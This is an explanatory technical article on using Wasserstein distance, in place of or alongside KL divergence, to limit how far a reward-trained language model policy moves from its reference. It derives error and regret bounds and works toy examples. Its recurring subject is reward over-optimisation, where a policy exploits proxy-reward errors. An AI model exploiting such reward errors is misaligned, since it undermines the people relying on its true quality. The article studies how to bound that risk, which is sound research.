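# Wasserstein distance as a limit on how far a trained policy moves from its reference, and its use in robust alignment

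## What Wasserstein distance measures between two policies

Wasserstein distance measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It equals the smallest average distance that probability must move between outcomes to turn the first distribution into the second, where similar outcomes are close together and very different outcomes are far apart. Economists and computer scientists had used it for decades before anyone applied it to language models. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, researchers train a model to score higher on some measure of quality and use Wasserstein distance to cap or penalise how far it moves from an earlier version they trust.

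### Reward training and the KL penalty

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every response it could write. This distribution is the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and score), where a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard method of training on human judgements into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect judgements about which of two responses is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its responses get high scores from the reward model.

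The score in the last step is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, the quality that people care about, which nobody can compute directly. The reward error is the proxy reward minus the true reward, and it can be large for one response and zero for another.

Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the model from before the last step, the reference policy, and maximise

average proxy reward − β · D(trained policy, reference policy)

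where D measures how far apart the two policies are and β sets the price of moving. The usual choice for D is KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), the average log ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The sum runs over all responses y, which are too many to add up, so developers sample responses from the trained policy and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. This takes little compute. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular choice as of 2026. He also notes that many developers of reasoning models dropped it, partly because their rewards, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right, are less open to exploitation.

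The penalty is meant to prevent over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising during training while the true reward falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This let them compute a "true" reward while they optimised against smaller proxies. The true reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and both the rise and the fall were simple functions of the square root of the KL divergence.

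*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve also fits methods that train the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that, with a proxy reward learned from M preference comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). A budget far above log M therefore adds risk without increasing the achievable gain.

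The rise and fall is not inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy reward that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy gives every response the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so picking the best-scoring response from ever more samples does no harm. Optimization does harm only if the proxy's error differs between the responses the policy gives up and those that replace them. How much the error can differ between two responses plausibly depends on how different the responses are, which KL divergence does not take into account.

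### The least cost of moving probability

To define a Wasserstein distance, someone must first choose a ground cost d(x, y), which gives a number for how different each pair of outputs is. In the standard definition, the ground cost must behave like an ordinary distance. It is zero only between an output and itself, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third output is never shorter than going directly.

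The next ingredient is a plan for moving probability. Call the two distributions P and Q. A coupling Γ lists, for every pair of outputs, how much probability moves from x to y. The amounts that leave x must add up to P(x), and the amounts that arrive at y must add up to Q(y). Each coupling has a total cost, the sum of every amount times the ground cost of its move. The 1-Wasserstein distance, W1, is the total cost of the cheapest coupling:

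W1(P, Q) = min over Γ of Σ Γ(x, y) · d(x, y)

W1 is usually explained by picturing a heap of earth. If P is the heap's current shape and Q is the shape it should have, W1 is the least work, measured as weight times distance, needed to reshape it. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that if P puts all its probability on one output x and Q puts all of its probability on a different output y, then W1 is d(x, y), which is small when x and y are similar. The KL divergence between the same two distributions is infinite however similar x and y are.

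A more general version raises the ground cost to a power p before averaging and takes the p-th root afterwards:

Wp(P, Q) = ( min over Γ of Σ Γ(x, y) · d(x, y)ᵖ )¹ᐟᵖ

With p = 2 this is W2, which squares the length of each move, so long moves count disproportionately more. For the same pair of distributions and the same ground cost, W1 is never larger than W2. A cap on W2 therefore also caps W1 at the same value, but the converse does not hold.

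Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781, when he wanted to cut the cost of carting soil for fortifications. He sent all the soil from each spot to a single destination. Leonid Kantorovich defined the distance in 1939 while planning the movement of goods in the Soviet economy. His formulation allows the stock at one place to be split between several destinations, which makes the problem far easier to solve. In 1970, Roland Dobrushin named the distance after Leonid Vaseršteĭn, who had used it in a 1969 paper on large systems of automata. The German spelling, Wasserstein, became standard.

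### Cat, kitten and table

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) motivates the distance with a model that must name the animal in a picture of a small cat. We can work through a simplified version with three possible outputs by hand.

Suppose a policy names a small cat by answering "cat", "kitten" or "table". The ground cost is 1 between "cat" and "kitten", and 10 between "table" and either of the others. The reference policy gives the three answers probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), in that order. One trained policy, the kitten policy, swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "kitten" to give (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Another, the table policy, swaps those of "cat" and "table" to give (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

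For the kitten policy, the "table" term of the KL divergence is zero because its probability has not changed. The other two terms are 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.1), which add up to 0.7 · ln 8, or 1.46 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The table policy has the same terms in a different order, so its KL divergence is also 1.46 nats. Total variation, the share of probability that has to move, is 0.7 for both.

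The optimal coupling for the kitten policy moves 0.7 of the probability from "cat" to "kitten", a distance of 1, and leaves the rest in place, so W1 is 0.7. For the table policy, the optimal coupling moves the same amount from "cat" to "table", a distance of 10, so W1 is 7.

Another policy, with probabilities (0.73, 0.10, 0.17), behaves almost exactly like the reference but answers "table" a little more often.

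| Distance from the reference | Kitten policy | Table policy | Occasional-table policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0.02 |
| Total variation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| W1 | 0.7 | 7 | 0.7 |
| W2 | 0.84 | 8.37 | 2.65 |

Under W1, moving a small amount of probability a long way counts the same as moving ten times as much a tenth of the distance. Under W2, the occasional-table policy is about three times as far from the reference as the kitten policy, which is a reason to prefer W2 if the main worry is rare but drastic changes in behaviour. KL divergence gives the opposite order, with the occasional-table policy by far the nearest of the three. Gao and colleagues made a related point about KL, that very small, well-aimed changes can alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

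All the extra information in the W1 row comes from the ground cost. If every move between different outputs has a cost of 1, W1 becomes total variation, which is 0.7 for both of the main policies. If "cat" and "table" are mistakenly set close together, the table policy will look harmless under W1. Zhu and colleagues stress that the ground cost is a modelling choice, since changing it alone can change which coupling is optimal. The ground cost also sets the units of W1. Multiplying every ground cost by ten multiplies W1 by ten, so a limit of "0.7" is meaningless without the scale, and developers have to reset β whenever they change that scale.

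### The largest difference any smooth score can show

There is another way to compute W1, and it is the reason the distance matters for errors in rewards. Take any function f that gives each output a number. Its Lipschitz constant is the most that f can change per unit of ground cost. If the constant is 1, f can differ by at most 1 between "cat" and "kitten" and by at most 10 between "cat" and "table". Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality states that W1 is the largest difference in average that any such function can show between the two distributions:

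W1(P, Q) = max over f with Lipschitz constant at most 1 of ( average of f under P − average of f under Q )

(When there are infinitely many outputs, the maximum may be a value that functions only approach.)

Half of this is easy to prove. Take any coupling Γ between P and Q. The difference between the averages of f under P and Q equals the sum of Γ(x, y) · (f(x) − f(y)), because summing Γ over y gives P and summing it over x gives Q. Each f(x) − f(y) is at most d(x, y), so the sum is at most the cost of the coupling. This holds for every permitted function and every coupling, so the largest difference is at most the smallest cost. The harder half, which Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved, is that the two are equal.

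In the example, the two bounds are equal. Let f be 10 for "table" and 0 for "cat" and "kitten", which respects the limit of 1 per unit of cost. Its average is 8 under the table policy and 1 under the reference, so W1 is at least 7. The coupling above has a cost of 7, so W1 is also at most 7. W1 is therefore exactly 7, and there is no need to search through other couplings. For the kitten policy, the function that is 1 for "kitten" and 0 elsewhere has averages of 0.8 and 0.1, and the difference of 0.7 again equals the coupling's cost.

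Kantorovich thought in terms of prices. Suppose f is the price of coal in each town, and the prices in any two towns differ by no more than the cost of carting a load between them. Then a merchant who moves the whole stock from one set of towns to another increases its value by no more than the total cost of carting it.

The proxy reward, the true reward and the error between them are all functions that give each output a number. If such a function changes by at most L per unit of ground cost, then by duality its average scores under any two policies differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between the policies.

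This form applies only to W1. For W2 and other costs, the dual problem has two functions, u and v, with the condition that u(x) + v(y) never exceeds the cost of moving from x to y. Researchers can also use the dual to estimate W1 from samples, by training a neural network, called a "critic", to approximate f. Solving for the coupling directly requires computation that grows roughly with the cube of the number of outcomes, so much of the research on language models uses Sinkhorn distance, an approximation that adds an entropy term and is much faster to compute.

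### Which distributions to compare

The distance between two policies also depends on which distributions are compared, because a policy gives rise to several. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it has a distribution over the next token. Together these make up a distribution over whole responses. Passing the responses through an encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, gives a distribution over embeddings. If the model can act, its policy also gives rise to a distribution over the situations it brings about.

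A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. An assistant manages a file server, and a user asks whether an old backup folder is safe to delete. The reference policy starts its answer with "No" 90% of the time and "Yes" 10% of the time. It then gives a 49-word explanation that depends only on that first word, and the two explanations differ at every position. After a "Yes", the assistant deletes the folder.

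One trained policy, the flipped policy, starts with "Yes" nine times in ten and then continues as the reference would. Another, the reworded policy, keeps the reference's odds of "Yes" and "No" but replaces each of the 49 words of explanation with a synonym. We assume that the reference, given the reworded text so far, would return to its own wording at every next word. We also assume that the encoder places the "Yes" and "No" answers 0.3 apart, and an answer and its reworded version 0.05 apart.

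| What the distance compares | Ground cost | Flipped policy | Reworded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next tokens, summed over positions | 1 between different words | 0.8 | 49 |
| Whole responses | number of positions with different words | 40 | 49 |
| Embeddings of responses | distance between the two vectors | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| State of the server afterwards | 100 between "folder there" and "folder gone" | 80 | 0 |

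The rows have different units, so the distances should be compared only within each row. Measured by the next-token sum, the policy that harmlessly rewords the answer is about sixty times further from the reference than the policy that reverses it. Measured over whole responses, the two policies' distances from the reference are fairly similar. The policy that reverses the answer is further away when measured by embeddings or server states, and by server states the rewording policy has not moved at all.

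The gap between 0.8 and 40 for the flipped policy arises because the two models agree on everything that follows once they are given the same first word. The next-token sum therefore records a single disagreement at the start, while the finished responses differ in all 50 places. KL divergence for the flipped policy is 1.76 nats whether it is added up token by token or computed for whole responses. Na and colleagues use this identity to write the KL penalty on responses as a sum of next-token terms, then replace each term with a Wasserstein distance between next-token distributions. The resulting penalty is usable, but it is not the Wasserstein distance between responses. Their ground cost is the distance between token embeddings, which would lower the 49 considerably, since synonyms tend to lie close together. The penalty would still count the reversal of the answer only at the first position.

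Next-token distributions are more practical to compare because the model computes them in full at every step. There are too many possible responses to do the same for whole responses, so comparing those requires samples, as well as a sensible ground cost between long texts. Embeddings can supply that ground cost, but the distance then depends on the encoder. If the encoder gives two responses the same vector, the distance between them is zero, and the policy can swap one for the other without using up any of its limit. If the encoder placed "safe to delete" and "not safe to delete" very close together, the flipped policy would appear almost as close to the reference as the reworded one.

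For agents that act over many steps, such as robots, the natural object is often the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it for a state s and an action a as

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · expected sum over steps t of γᵗ · [1 if the agent is in s and takes a at step t, otherwise 0]

where γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. An agent's total reward, suitably scaled, is just the average reward under this distribution, so duality applies to it directly. The usual alternative is to compare the two policies' action distributions in each state, which leaves out where the actions lead. A small change of steering at one bend barely alters the distribution over steering angles, yet the car may spend the rest of the journey in a ditch. Laidlaw and colleagues penalised changes in occupancy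 measures with the χ² divergence, which like KL has no ground cost, and got higher true reward than with penalties on action distributions. Their result supports the choice of object and is silent on Wasserstein distance as such.

Action distributions remain popular in control because they are easy to handle. Many robot policies are normal distributions over motor commands, and W2 between two normal distributions has an exact formula. When both have the same spread, W2 is the distance between the two average commands.

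Some methods count which states appeared in a run but ignore when they appeared. Zhu and colleagues warn that this loses information about time. An agent that asks for permission and then deletes a folder could have the same count as one that deletes the folder and then asks. Researchers who care about the order have to build it into the ground cost or the couplings they allow, or compare whole trajectories.

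Averaging over prompts can also hide a large change. Each prompt has its own distribution over responses, and so its own distance, but training objectives such as the one from Na and colleagues average the penalty over prompts. If a policy stays the same on 999 prompts and moves by 40 on one more, the average distance is only 0.04. A cap on the average would allow that change, while a cap on each prompt's distance might not.

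## Theory: how a Wasserstein limit bounds the harm from reward errors

Suppose developers train a policy on a proxy reward and keep it within a Wasserstein distance ε of the reference policy. The proxy reward will normally rise, but part of the rise may come from error in the proxy. If this error changes only gradually between similar outputs, the coupling between the two policies limits how much of the rise the error can cause. The bounds below are for a single prompt. They also hold on average over prompts if ε limits the average distance and the same Lipschitz constant covers the error on every prompt.

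### How far the proxy can overstate an improvement

Let r̂ be the proxy reward, r the true reward and e = r̂ − r the reward error. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of e. A policy's gain is its average reward minus the reference policy's average reward.

The coupling argument behind duality applies to the error as well. If Γ is the cheapest coupling from the reference to the trained policy, then

proxy gain − true gain = Σ Γ(x, y) · (e(y) − e(x)) ≤ Σ Γ(x, y) · L · d(x, y) = L · W1 ≤ Lε

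The proxy therefore overstates the improvement by at most Lε. If the proxy reward has risen by more than Lε, the true reward must have risen too. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant has L = 0, so it does not overstate the improvement.

In the earlier example, the reference policy answers "cat", "kitten" and "table" with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Suppose the proxy rewards for these answers are 0, 0.5 and 8, and the true rewards are 0, 0.5 and −8. The errors are then 0, 0 and 16. The error changes fastest between "table" and the other two answers, by 16 points over a distance of 10, so L = 1.6.

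With ε = 1, a policy can move 0.1 of the probability from "cat" to "table", which gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The average proxy reward then rises by 0.8, from 0.85 to 1.65, while the average true reward falls by 0.8, from −0.75 to −1.55. These changes differ by 1.6, which equals Lε, so tightening the bound requires more assumptions about the error.

Other bounds use the size of the error instead of its slope. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus 2H times the largest error, where H is the number of steps. With one step and a largest error of 16, the bound on the overstatement is 32 points, however little the policy moves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a bound that depends on how far the policy moves. If all errors lie in a range of width M, the overstatement is at most M · √(KL/2), or 2.4 points for the policy above.

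The Wasserstein bound is the tightest of the three here because the error is on the most distant answer. If the error of 16 were on "kitten" instead, L would be 16, and the Wasserstein bound for the same policy would be 16 while the KL bound stayed at 2.4.

A small ε does not limit the harm if the reward error can jump between nearby points. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives an extreme case. The reference puts all its probability on one point of a line, where the reward is 0, and the reward is 1 everywhere else. Any ε above zero then lets the policy move all its probability a tiny distance and collect the full reward of 1, which is no real gain if that reward is entirely error.

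L is always finite when there are finitely many outputs, but it can be very large if two outputs with very different errors lie close together. Developers can't compute L directly because they don't know the true reward. Even for a known function, the Lipschitz constant is hard to estimate. *Adversarially Robust Kernel Smoothing* (2021) notes this difficulty for general classes of models, such as neural networks. Whether the errors of real reward models have a usefully small L is an empirical question.

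### Regret inside the limit

The same argument limits how much developers lose by choosing a policy with the wrong reward. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest average proxy reward within distance ε of the reference, and π* the policy with the highest average true reward within the same distance. The regret of π̂ is the true reward lost by using it instead of π*. Since the true reward is the proxy reward minus the error,

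regret = (proxy reward of π* − proxy reward of π̂) + (average error under π̂ − average error under π*)

The first bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest proxy reward. The second is at most L times the distance between π̂ and π*. Both policies are within ε of the reference, so by the triangle inequality they are at most 2ε apart. The regret is therefore at most 2Lε. If training stops with the proxy reward δ below the best achievable, the bound becomes 2Lε + δ.

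In the example, the best policy within ε = 1, π*, moves all of the "table" probability to "kitten", which raises the true reward by 0.85. The policy with the highest proxy reward, π̂, lowers the true reward by 0.8, so its regret is 1.65, about half of the permitted 3.2. The average errors of the two policies differ by the full 3.2, but the regret is this difference minus the 1.55 points by which π̂ beats π* on the proxy. If the proxy were nearly flat, the regret could come close to 2Lε.

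This guarantee compares π̂ only with policies inside the limit. A limit of zero gives no regret but also allows no improvement over the reference. Raising the limit allows better policies but increases the possible loss in proportion.

### The best policy under a cap

Finding the best policy under a cap looks like a search over every possible distribution. Its dual reduces the search to one number λ, a price per unit of distance. The highest average proxy reward within distance ε is

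min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E_ref[ max over y′ of ( r̂(y′) − λ · d(y, y′) ) ] }

where E_ref is the average over outputs y of the reference policy.

The formula comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that perform well under the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one. In that field, the reference is the observed data and the function being maximised is a loss. The same mathematics applies if the reference is a policy and the function is a proxy reward. The "worst" distribution is then the policy that over-optimises the proxy most within the distance limit. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) gave a proof that constructs this distribution, and Zhang and colleagues later gave a shorter one that covers almost any cost and reward.

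One half of the proof takes a few lines. For any price λ and any policy π inside the cap, with cheapest coupling Γ,

E_π[r̂] ≤ E_π[r̂] + λ(ε − W1) = λε + Σ Γ(y, y′) · ( r̂(y′) − λ · d(y, y′) ) ≤ λε + E_ref[ max over y′ of ( r̂(y′) − λ · d(y, y′) ) ]

The first step adds a nonnegative amount, because W1 is at most ε. The last step replaces every destination in the coupling with the best one. So no policy inside the cap can score above the formula's value at any λ.

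Some λ makes the two sides equal. To show this, Zhang and colleagues plot the best achievable proxy reward against ε. The curve never falls, and it is concave because mixing two policies half and half gives a policy whose reward is the average of theirs and whose distance from the reference is at most the average of their distances. At every point, a concave curve touches a tangent line, and it lies on or below all of these lines. Each λ gives a line with slope λ, and the height of that line at ε = 0 is the best achievable value of reward minus λ times distance. Minimising over λ picks out the line that touches the curve at the chosen ε.

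The inner maximum also shows where the best policy moves probability. From each reference output y, the policy moves probability to the output y′ with the highest proxy reward minus λ times its distance from y. Often y′ is y itself. If two outputs tie, the policy can split the probability between them so that the total distance uses up the cap.

In the example, "table" already has the highest proxy reward and always stays where it is. The other two answers depend on the price:

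| λ | Best destination from "cat" | Best destination from "kitten" | Value of the formula at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "table" | "table" | 8.00 |
| 0.50 | "table" | "table" | 4.00 |
| 0.78 | "table" | "kitten" | 1.79 |
| 0.80 | "cat" or "table" (tie) | "kitten" | 1.65 |
| 1.00 | "cat" | "kitten" | 1.85 |

The minimum is at λ = 0.8, where staying at "cat" has a value of 0 and moving to "table" has a value of 8 − 0.8 · 10 = 0. The cap allows 0.1 of the probability to move a distance of 10, so the best policy under the cap is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the one that lowered the true reward by 0.8.

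Each extra unit of distance that the cap ε allows adds 0.8 to the proxy reward and takes 0.8 from the true reward, until ε reaches 8 and no "cat" probability is left to move.

For a cap on W2, the formula uses d² in place of d and ε² in place of ε. The distance term for a move to "table" rises from 10 to 100, while the term for a move from "cat" to "kitten" stays at 1. With a W2 cap of 1, the best policy moves almost all of the "cat" probability to "kitten" and only 0.002 of it to "table". The proxy reward rises by 0.42 and the true reward by 0.38. Part of the difference from the W1 result arises because a W2 cap of 1 is stricter than a W1 cap of 1. The result also depends on the serious error being far away. If it were on "kitten", this cap would let all of the "cat" probability move there.

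### A penalty as a game against an adversary

Most training objectives use a penalty instead of a cap, and maximise the average proxy reward minus β · W1. By duality, β · W1 is the largest difference in average between the two policies that any function g with Lipschitz constant at most β can show. Subtracting it from the proxy gain gives

E_π[r̂] − E_ref[r̂] − β · W1 = min over g of { E_π[r̂ − g] − E_ref[r̂ − g] }

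The term E_ref[r̂] is the same for every trained policy, so including it doesn't change which policy is best.

The right-hand side describes a game in which developers choose a policy, and then an imagined adversary subtracts from the proxy whichever permitted function g makes the improvement over the reference smallest. Each g is a possible reward error, and r̂ − g is the true reward if g is the actual error. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as maximising the worst-case improvement over the reference.

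If the real error has a Lipschitz constant of at most β, the true gain is at least the penalised gain, which is the proxy gain minus β · W1. The reference has a penalised gain of zero, so the policy that maximises the penalised gain cannot have a lower true reward than the reference. Training doesn't have to find this policy, because any policy with a positive penalised gain has a higher true reward than the reference, provided that β is large enough to cover the error.

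If β exceeds the proxy reward's Lipschitz constant, though, the best policy is the reference itself. Moving the policy can raise the proxy reward by at most that constant per unit of distance, so the penalty for any move is larger than the gain.

The adversary in the game could then subtract the entire proxy, since all of it might be error. The dual formula gives the same result. *Adversarially Robust Kernel Smoothing* shows that the inner maximum, as a function of y, is the smallest function with Lipschitz constant λ that never lies below the original. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) includes a proof that this function equals the original when λ is at least the original's Lipschitz constant.

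The proxy in the example has a Lipschitz constant of 0.8, from the 8 points between "cat" and "table", and the error has a constant of 1.6. The guarantee therefore requires β to be at least 1.6, and the policy stops moving once β exceeds 0.8. That is reasonable for such a bad proxy, but it means a guaranteed penalty permits training only if the reward error is less steep than the proxy reward.

The example also shows that a penalty can be harder to tune than a cap. The policy stays at the reference when β is 0.81, but when β is 0.79 all of the "cat" probability moves to "table", W1 jumps to 8 and the true reward falls by 6.4. Reward and distance both grow in proportion to the probability moved, so no β makes the capped policy (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) the only optimum. When β is 0.8, the capped policy ties with the reference and with every policy in between.

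Penalising the square of W1 would remove the jump. The best distance from the reference would then be 0.4/β until the "cat" probability reached zero, so β = 0.4 would reproduce the cap of 1.

If the outputs are unbounded, the jump can be infinite. *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) covers functions that keep growing at their steepest rate as the outputs become more extreme. For these functions, the inner maximum is infinite whenever the penalty per unit of distance is below that rate.

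The objective that Na and colleagues use for language models has this penalty form, but it applies to next tokens instead of whole responses. With exact Wasserstein distances, the matching adversary would alter the scores of individual next tokens, within limits set by the distances between tokens. The equivalence for whole responses does not apply to this objective.

### Which errors a KL penalty guards against

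Other penalties have adversaries too. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general version for reinforcement learning, with penalties on the distribution of states and actions that the agent visits. For any convex penalty Ω with strength β, the best penalised reward equals the outcome of a game in which an adversary replaces the reward with r̂ − g. The adversary tries to make the highest achievable reward as low as possible, and pays a price for g:

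price of g = max over μ of ( Σ μ(x) · g(x) − β · Ω(μ) )

The sum runs over all pairs x of a state and an action, and μ can be any set of weights on these pairs, including negative ones. The amount counted against the adversary is the convex conjugate of the penalty. When Ω is the W1 distance from the reference, extended to such weights through its dual formula, the conjugate is the average of g under the reference if g has a Lipschitz constant of at most β. For a steeper g, μ can put ever more positive weight on one pair and balance it with negative weight on another, so the conjugate is infinite and the adversary cannot use that g. Because the average of g under the reference counts against the adversary, the game is about improvement over the reference. If the adversary subtracts ten points from every output, the conjugate rises by ten points and cancels the effect.

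Husain and colleagues derived the Wasserstein case for imitation learning, where an expert's behaviour replaces the reference and there is no proxy reward. They also proved that the penalised policy is optimal for the worst-case reward without a penalty. Their experiments used a different penalty, which favours randomness in the agent's actions. They trained agents on deliberately corrupted rewards in two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot, and tested them on the original rewards. A moderate penalty gave better results than none, and a strong one made them worse.

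Later work has extended this result. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) starts from a chosen set of possible rewards and derives the penalty that guards against them. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an explicit set of rewards for any convex penalty on the actions in a state. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the connection to prove a lower bound on a policy's reward when the reward function is uncertain.

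Other methods use a Wasserstein uncertainty set. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts one around the learned reward, and *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) puts one around the preference data.

For KL divergence, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out exactly which changes to the reward the adversary can make. With a penalty of β · KL, it may subtract any function g that satisfies

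Σ π_ref(y) · exp( g(y)/β ) ≤ 1

(Brekelmans and colleagues write the strength of the penalty as 1/β, so their β is the inverse of this one.) For every such g, the policy's average modified reward is at least its average proxy reward minus β · KL. The most damaging choice is

g(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

This lowers the reward of outputs that training made more likely and raises the reward of those it made less likely. The adversary cannot subtract from every output at once, because the sum would exceed 1. For the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward, the modified reward is the same for every output, so shifting probability between outputs gains nothing.

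This condition limits the adversary according to how likely each output is under the reference, and it doesn't involve the ground cost. The value of g(y) can be at most β · log(1/π_ref(y)), which is 2.3β for an output with a probability of one in ten and 13.8β for one with a probability of one in a million. A KL penalty therefore guards against large overestimates on outputs that the reference rarely produces, even if they mean nearly the same as its usual ones. A W1 penalty guards against overestimates that grow with distance from the reference's outputs, regardless of how likely the distant outputs are.

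In the three-answer example, if training moves 0.1 of the probability from "cat" to "table", the KL adversary's best choice is to subtract 0.69β from "table" and add 0.13β to "cat". If the same probability goes to "kitten" instead, the adversary changes "kitten" and "cat" by the same amounts. Under a W1 penalty, the adversary can lower "table" by 10β relative to "cat", but "kitten" only by β. The two penalties measure β in different units, so 0.69β and 10β are not comparable, but the ratio of the change in "table" to the change in "kitten" is. That ratio is 1 for the KL adversary and can be 10 for the W1 adversary.

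Which set is more useful depends on where the proxy reward model is wrong. The KL set is better when the model makes its worst mistakes on odd strings that are rare but close in meaning to normal answers. The Wasserstein set suits a model that is accurate near the reference's answers and gets worse as the meaning changes.

### Policies that act over many steps

For an agent that acts over many steps, the Lε and 2Lε bounds still hold if ε limits the distance between occupancy measures and rewards are suitably scaled. If ε instead limits the distance between action distributions in each state, the bound must also account for the states those actions lead to.

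Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, proved a bound of this kind for agents that imitate an expert:

difference in total reward ≤ L_Q / (1 − γ) · average W1 between the two policies' action distributions

The average is over the states that the expert visits, and γ is again the discount on later steps. L_Q is the Lipschitz constant of the imitator's Q-function, which gives the expected total reward after taking a given action in a given state. The proof works for any reward function, so replacing the reward with the reward error gives a multi-step version of the Lε bound. This version requires the accumulated error to be smooth.

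A reward error that is smooth at every step can add up to a total error that is not smooth, because small differences between states can grow. Maran and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has only one action. The reward changes by 1 per unit of distance, and the gap between two nearby states grows by 15% at each step until they reach the edge of the space. With a discount factor of γ = 0.75, the Lipschitz constant of the total reward is 1/(1 − 0.75 · 1.15), or about 7.3. With γ = 0.9, the product 0.9 · 1.15 exceeds 1, and the total reward has no finite Lipschitz constant. Discount factors in practice are usually close to 1, so Maran and colleagues consider the usual condition for a finite constant often unrealistic.

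They offer a weaker condition, Hölder continuity, under which the difference between two values is at most a constant times dᵅ, for some power α no greater than 1. They prove that a suitable α exists whenever the environment and the policy are Lipschitz. The resulting bound shrinks in proportion to εᵅ instead of ε. With α = 0.5, a cap a hundred times tighter lowers the bound only tenfold.

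## Theory: how Wasserstein and KL limits differ

A Wasserstein limit restricts how far probability moves, whereas a KL limit restricts how much more often the policy gives an output than the reference does. Suppose the reference gives some response with a probability of 0.000001 and training raises this to 0.01, taking the extra probability proportionally from all the other responses. The KL divergence is

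0.01 · ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

The KL divergence here is 0.08 nats whether the response is a harmless paraphrase or advice to delete a database, and whether the proxy overrates it by one point or by a million. W1, by contrast, is about 0.01 · D, where D is the average distance between this response and the ones it replaces, so it is 0.01 if D is 1 and 10 if D is 1,000.

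### What KL does well

KL divergence needs no ground cost, so it doesn't depend on the quality of an encoder. It is also easy to divide among the tokens of a response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical implementation in which each token receives its own share of the penalty, while the reward model's score is applied only at the end of the response.

A KL budget also means the same thing for every task. A simple way to use a reward model is to sample n responses from the reference and keep the best. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved under mild conditions that the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. For the best of 100 responses, that is 3.6 nats, whatever the topic or reward model. W1 has no such general bound, because it depends on how different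 the 100 responses are.

The policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r̂(y)/β )

The best policy under a KL limit gives each output its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the output's proxy reward, so it never produces an output that the reference never produces. The best policy under a Wasserstein limit will move probability to such an output if the proxy reward there is high enough to justify the distance. KL's restriction is an advantage if developers trained the reward model on the reference's responses, because the model's scores for anything else are guesses.

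### Outputs the reference would never give

KL divergence becomes infinite if a policy gives an output that the reference never would, while Wasserstein distance stays finite. Zhu and colleagues note that early in imitation learning, an agent often visits states that the expert never visited. KL is then undefined or dominated by regions where one of the densities is close to zero, so it gives the agent little useful guidance at the stage when the agent most needs it.

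The KL divergence between language models is rarely infinite, because the models normally give every token a positive probability, but it can be very large even when the meaning of an answer doesn't change. For example, a reference medical assistant might almost always write "paracetamol" and give "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug, a probability of one in a billion. A policy that always uses the American name then has a KL divergence of ln(10⁹), or about 20.7 nats, from the reference. If an encoder places the two answers 0.02 apart, W1 is about 0.02.

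Now suppose the assistant almost always writes "500 mg" and gives "5,000 mg" a probability of one in a billion. Switching to the dangerous dose also has a KL divergence of 20.7 nats, and the encoder might also place the two answers 0.02 apart, since they differ by only a few characters. A KL limit of a few nats would block both switches, and a W1 limit of 0.1 would allow both. Developers could make the Wasserstein limit block only the dangerous switch by choosing a ground cost that places different doses far apart, but no KL limit can allow one switch and block the other, because their divergences are equal.

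A KL limit blocks the wrong dose only if the policy gives it often. If the policy gives it in one answer in a hundred, the KL divergence is 0.15 nats, well within a budget of a few nats.

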